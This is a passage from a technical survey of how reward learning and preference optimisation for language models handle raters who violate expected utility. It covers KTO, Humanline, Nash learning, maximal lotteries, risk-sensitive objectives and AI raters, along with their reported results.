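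The result depends heavily on whether the assumptions fit. The previous section's rater, who answered 79%, valued the good reply at 0.60 and didn't treat it as already theirs. Correcting only for the weighting curve recovers the 0.60, but the full formula gives 0.50. Applying the curve alone to the median answers of Bleichrodt and colleagues' 65 economics students shows a different problem:

| | Recorded values | Values after correction |
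|---|---|---|
| Milder condition | 0.68 and 0.49 | 0.52 and 0.70 |
| More severe condition | 0.57 and 0.37 | 0.46 and 0.61 |

In each cell, the first value comes from a question with a sure outcome and the second from a question with gambles on both sides. The correction reverses the disagreement but shrinks it only slightly. A developer should therefore estimate the curve from the raters' own answers before correcting anything.

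### Modelling the distortion

Two training methods borrow directly from prospect theory. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses the theory's account of gains and losses but leaves out probability weighting, because people do not see the full distribution of a language model's outputs. Leaving it out is sensible when people label finished replies.

KTO needs only a mark of "desirable" or "undesirable" for each reply. It measures a reply's gain by how much more likely training has made it:

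g = log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) − z₀

The reference point z₀ estimates how far the policy as a whole has moved from its starting point. Training raises λ_D × σ(βg) for desirable replies and λ_U × σ(−βg) for undesirable ones, where σ is the logistic function and λ_D and λ_U set the weight of each kind. The curve flattens at both ends, so replies the model already scores very high or very low have little influence on training.

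Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or exceeded direct preference optimisation in models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. In one comparison, KTO scored 53.5% on school mathematics problems and direct preference optimisation scored 40.0%. Replacing KTO's curve with a straight line reduced its score on a set of hard reasoning tasks from 52.6% to 6.1%.

These results are good evidence for the training method but weak evidence about raters. The "gain" in the formula is a change in the model's probabilities, and nobody measured how raters value such a change. Training also doesn't benefit from loss aversion, a major part of prospect theory. By default, KTO weights desirable and undesirable replies equally. Halving λ_D, so that undesirable replies counted twice as much as desirable ones, lowered the reasoning score from 52.6% to 30.5%, even though that ratio is close to the 2.25 that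 Tversky and Kahneman estimated for people. Ethayarajh and colleagues also point out that the flat ends of the curve make training ignore mislabelled data, which could help even if raters were perfectly rational about risk.

Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) restore the probability weighting curve in *Humanline*. They assume that people distort the probabilities of a model's outputs as they distort those of money prizes, and conclude that training should use replies in the proportions people perceive. They suggest this is one reason online training, which keeps sampling new replies from the current model, usually works better than offline training on a fixed set.

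Their method changes existing training procedures in two ways. It regularly updates the reference model to match a recent version of the policy, and it limits how much any one word or word fragment can count. To set that limit, training takes the ratio between the fragment's probabilities under the policy and the reference model, and treats any ratio below 0.22 as 0.22 and any ratio above 4.48 as 4.48.

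On instruction-following, online training produced win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as those from offline training, and the humanline version closed that gap using the offline data. With one common algorithm, the humanline version was also over six times as fast as online training. On mathematics problems, it sampled new answers 1/64 as often and reached the same accuracy of 59.3%.

These results don't support the assumption about people. A reward model scored the replies and GPT-4.1 judged the final models, so no human perceived any probabilities. Most of the improvement came from updating the reference model, and without that, the method performed as badly as ordinary offline training. The method also worked on mathematics, where a program checks the answers.

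The link between the limits and the curve is weak too. In the theory, the limit is random, with a distribution that depends on the curve's parameter. With a parameter of 0.61, the random factor would average 0.38 and vary widely between 0 and 1. Liu and colleagues get fixed limits by letting two parameters of a more general distribution grow without bound, and these limits no longer depend on the 0.61. They then choose the limits by how well training works.

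Applying the curve to text also means using it for probabilities far outside the range in which Tversky and Kahneman trusted their formula. A reply made up of 100 word fragments, each with a probability of 50%, has a probability of about 8 in 10³¹. Under the theory, such a reply's weight is approximately its probability to the power 0.61, which is more than 500 billion times the probability itself. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the curve may not extend to generated text, and explain that measuring people's perceptions over so many possible outputs is intractable.

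A more direct approach is to ask raters about stated odds and estimate the curve and the rewards together. In Tung and colleagues' simulation, this helped only when the raters followed prospect theory.

### Replacing the reward with a win rate

A policy can be optimal for a person's preferences even when no reward function represents them, as Colaço Carr and colleagues showed. Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses this freedom to handle preferences that go round in a circle. It fits a model of how often people prefer one response to another, then looks for a policy that no other policy beats. It assumes that the win rate between two policies is the average of the win rates between their responses:

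V(π, π′) = Σ Σ π(y) π′(y′) P(y preferred to y′)

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) proves that this approach approximates a voting rule called maximal lotteries, which picks a probability distribution that is at least as popular as any other. Suppose two of three people prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red. Giving each colour a single score can't reproduce this cycle. But a policy that picks each colour a third of the time wins exactly half its contests against any single colour, so it is the maximal lottery.

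The rule also follows majority preferences. In another of their examples, three of five people rank blue first, red second and green third. The other two rank red first, green second and blue third. Blue beats each of the other colours by three votes to two, so the maximal lottery always picks blue. The Borda count gives red 7 points and blue 6, so ordinary RLHF would favour red.

Nash learning values mixtures by expected utility when the opponent π′ is fixed. Each response y has a single score, its win rate against π′, and a policy's value is the average of these scores weighted by the policy's probabilities. Adding the same share of error messages to two policies can't change which does better against that opponent, so the Allais and common ratio reversals can't occur. This also holds at the end of training, when the policy is a best response to a fixed copy of itself.

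Comparing two policies directly is different, because adding error messages to both also changes what each is compared against. Suppose a rater always prefers the excellent reply to the good one and the good one to the fallback. At full launch, the ambitious system gives the excellent reply 80% of the time, so it wins 80% of comparisons with the steady system. Now suppose errors replace 90% of each system's replies with the fallback. If the errors are independent, the ambitious system wins when it gives the excellent reply, which is 8% of the time. The steady system wins when it gives the good reply and the ambitious system gives the fallback, which is 10% × 92% = 9.2% of the time. The rest are ties, and counting each as half a win gives the steady system a win rate of 50.6%.

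This reversal violates independence, but in the opposite direction from the usual common ratio effect. If win rates follow the Bradley-Terry formula, shared failures can move the comparison only towards the steady system. The usual effect would require the excellent reply to beat the fallback by more than its margin over the good reply plus the good reply's margin over the fallback. So bilinear win rates allow cycles and some violations of independence, but they don't model Allais's answers well. No one checks these predictions with raters, who still see only single responses.

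A more practical problem is that win rates don't measure how severe a harm is. The 95-to-5 mixture beats the steady reply in 95% of contests whether the harmful reply is mildly annoying or deadly. A reply that always loses in direct contests already has a win rate of zero, so making it more dangerous doesn't change the result.

### Risk-sensitive objectives

*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, May 2026) introduces risk-sensitive preference games, which are meant to make Nash learning more cautious. They replace a response's average win rate with a measure that gives more weight to bad outcomes, such as the average over the worst part of the distribution. Suppose one response wins half the time against every possible opposing reply, while another always beats half of those replies and always loses to the rest. Both win 50% on average, but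 against the worst half of replies for each, the first still wins 50% of the time and the second never wins.

Horwitz and colleagues report that risk-adjusted policies had no statistically significant drop in win rate and were consistently safer, including on kinds of harm held out from training. This shows that the objective can be useful, but its main version takes risk over the opponent's reply and still averages the resulting scores over the policy's own replies. A 5% chance of the harmful reply therefore gets a weight of 5%, as before. They also allow for risk over prompts and over the replies used in training, but this affects only how training proceeds, not the target policy for each prompt.

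Reward learning can also treat disagreement between raters as a risk. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that predict a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single score. Their data mixed judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, with no labels to tell them apart. A helpful answer to a dangerous request therefore had a wide distribution, and a cautious developer could score it near the bottom of its range. Scoring responses this way reduced how often the model gave the higher score to a response that complied with a "jailbreak", a prompt designed to get around safety training, from 32.1% to 13.4% of cases. Accuracy at judging helpfulness stayed at 66.2%.

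This caution affects the score of each single response, and the optimiser still averages those scores over mixtures. The objective has to be non-linear in the policy's probabilities to represent a rater who gives extra weight to a 5% chance of harm. Lepel and Barakat's training method for prospect theory does this, and so does a limit on the total probability of harm. The developer has to specify the curve or the limit in advance.

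### AI raters

The last option is to use raters that do obey expected utility. Language models already supply much of the feedback used in training, and an AI rater can face the same choice hundreds of times in separate conversations with no memory of its earlier answers. This option assumes that the AI rater's choices satisfy the axioms and that its values match those of the people it replaces.

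Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested several families of models on all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Models that reason before answering complied more often than models that don't. But in the tests of independence, the researchers told the models to maximise their monetary gain. In their sample question, one option offers a 67% chance of $30, the other offers a 67% chance of $20, and both pay $10 otherwise. The first option is at least as good whatever happens, so a model can answer correctly without any attitude to risk.

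Tak and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, weighted probabilities almost linearly and chose gambles mainly by average payout, without being told to maximise money. Its choices were closer to expected utility than most people's are. But when the researchers asked the model to pretend to feel afraid, it almost never gambled. A developer who gives an AI rater a persona could therefore change its judgement of rare harms without meaning to.

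Other models behave differently. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) found that neither expected utility nor prospect theory captured the choices of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, so a developer can't assume that an AI rater will follow expected utility or make the usual human mistakes.

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investments by answering with a single word or letter, without reasoning first. The models ranked investments consistently and rejected clearly worse ones, and all were risk-averse to some degree. But the strength of their preferences changed with the order of the options and when a clearly worse third option appeared. This would distort scores that depend on choice frequencies, even if the ranking stayed the same. Each investment was described by its average return and standard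 deviation, so the experiment doesn't test independence over mixtures. Buchanan and Foster also fine-tuned a model to a chosen level of risk aversion, and its choices matched the target closely.

A model's consistency can also be much easier to measure than its values. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) estimates how closely choices follow expected utility, on a scale from random choice to perfect maximisation. In simulations, the method recovered this number well but revealed little about the beliefs and utilities behind the choices. When tested on two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it detected an effect of the randomness setting in two of four cases.

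If an AI rater violates the axioms, a developer could train it to comply. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes using theorems like von Neumann and Morgenstern's to do this. The developer generates many artificial choices, which need no human labels, records the model's answers, and computes a penalty that measures how far those answers are from fitting any consistent objective.

The simplest version concerns probabilities. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and a 50% chance of no rain. Someone could bet 50 cents against each at the model's odds and gain 5 cents whether or not it rains, so the penalty is 0.05 per dollar staked. If the probabilities were coherent, the penalty would be zero. Another version has the model divide money between investments that pay off in different circumstances, then checks whether a single set of beliefs and a single utility function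 with diminishing returns could explain all its choices.

Andrews proposes this but reports no training experiment. The full test of choices under uncertainty covers only amounts of money, and Andrews leaves lotteries over richer outcomes, which would include text, to future work. Another practical problem is that a model may change its answer when a question is reworded. Andrews suggests fixing one role for each set of questions, and the first version of the proposal would count inconsistent answers to reworded questions as violations.

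Even if the penalties worked completely, they would not ensure the right scores, because a rater can satisfy every axiom whatever value it gives the harmful reply. Andrews makes the same point about coherence in general, and treats the penalties as an addition to other training signals. The developer still needs people to judge how bad the harm is, which brings back the problem of setting the scale.

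### Which violations each option survives

If raters violate expected utility because they misjudge the odds, an option should keep that mistake out of the scores, but if they would stand by their choices after reflection, it should let the trained policy follow those choices. "Yes" in this table means the option does what the column requires.

| Option | Keeps misjudged odds out of the scores | Respects Allais choices that raters stand by | Represents cycles between single replies | Respects a wish for variety or a fair draw |
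|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure responses, combined by expected utility | Yes | No | No | No |
| Trade-off method | Yes, if raters weight a coin toss the same way every time | No | No | No |
| Correction with a standard curve | Only if the curve fits these raters | No | No | No |
| KTO | Yes, because raters see no odds | No | No | No |
| Fitted weighting curve | Only if the model of the distortion is right | Yes, if the policy maximises the weighted value | No | No |
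| Nash learning | Yes, because raters see no odds | No | Yes | Only when the mixture also wins on single replies |
| Risk-sensitive preference games | Yes, because raters see no odds | No | Yes | Only when the mixture also wins on single replies |
| AI raters trained to obey the axioms | Yes, if the training works | No | No, because it removes them | No |
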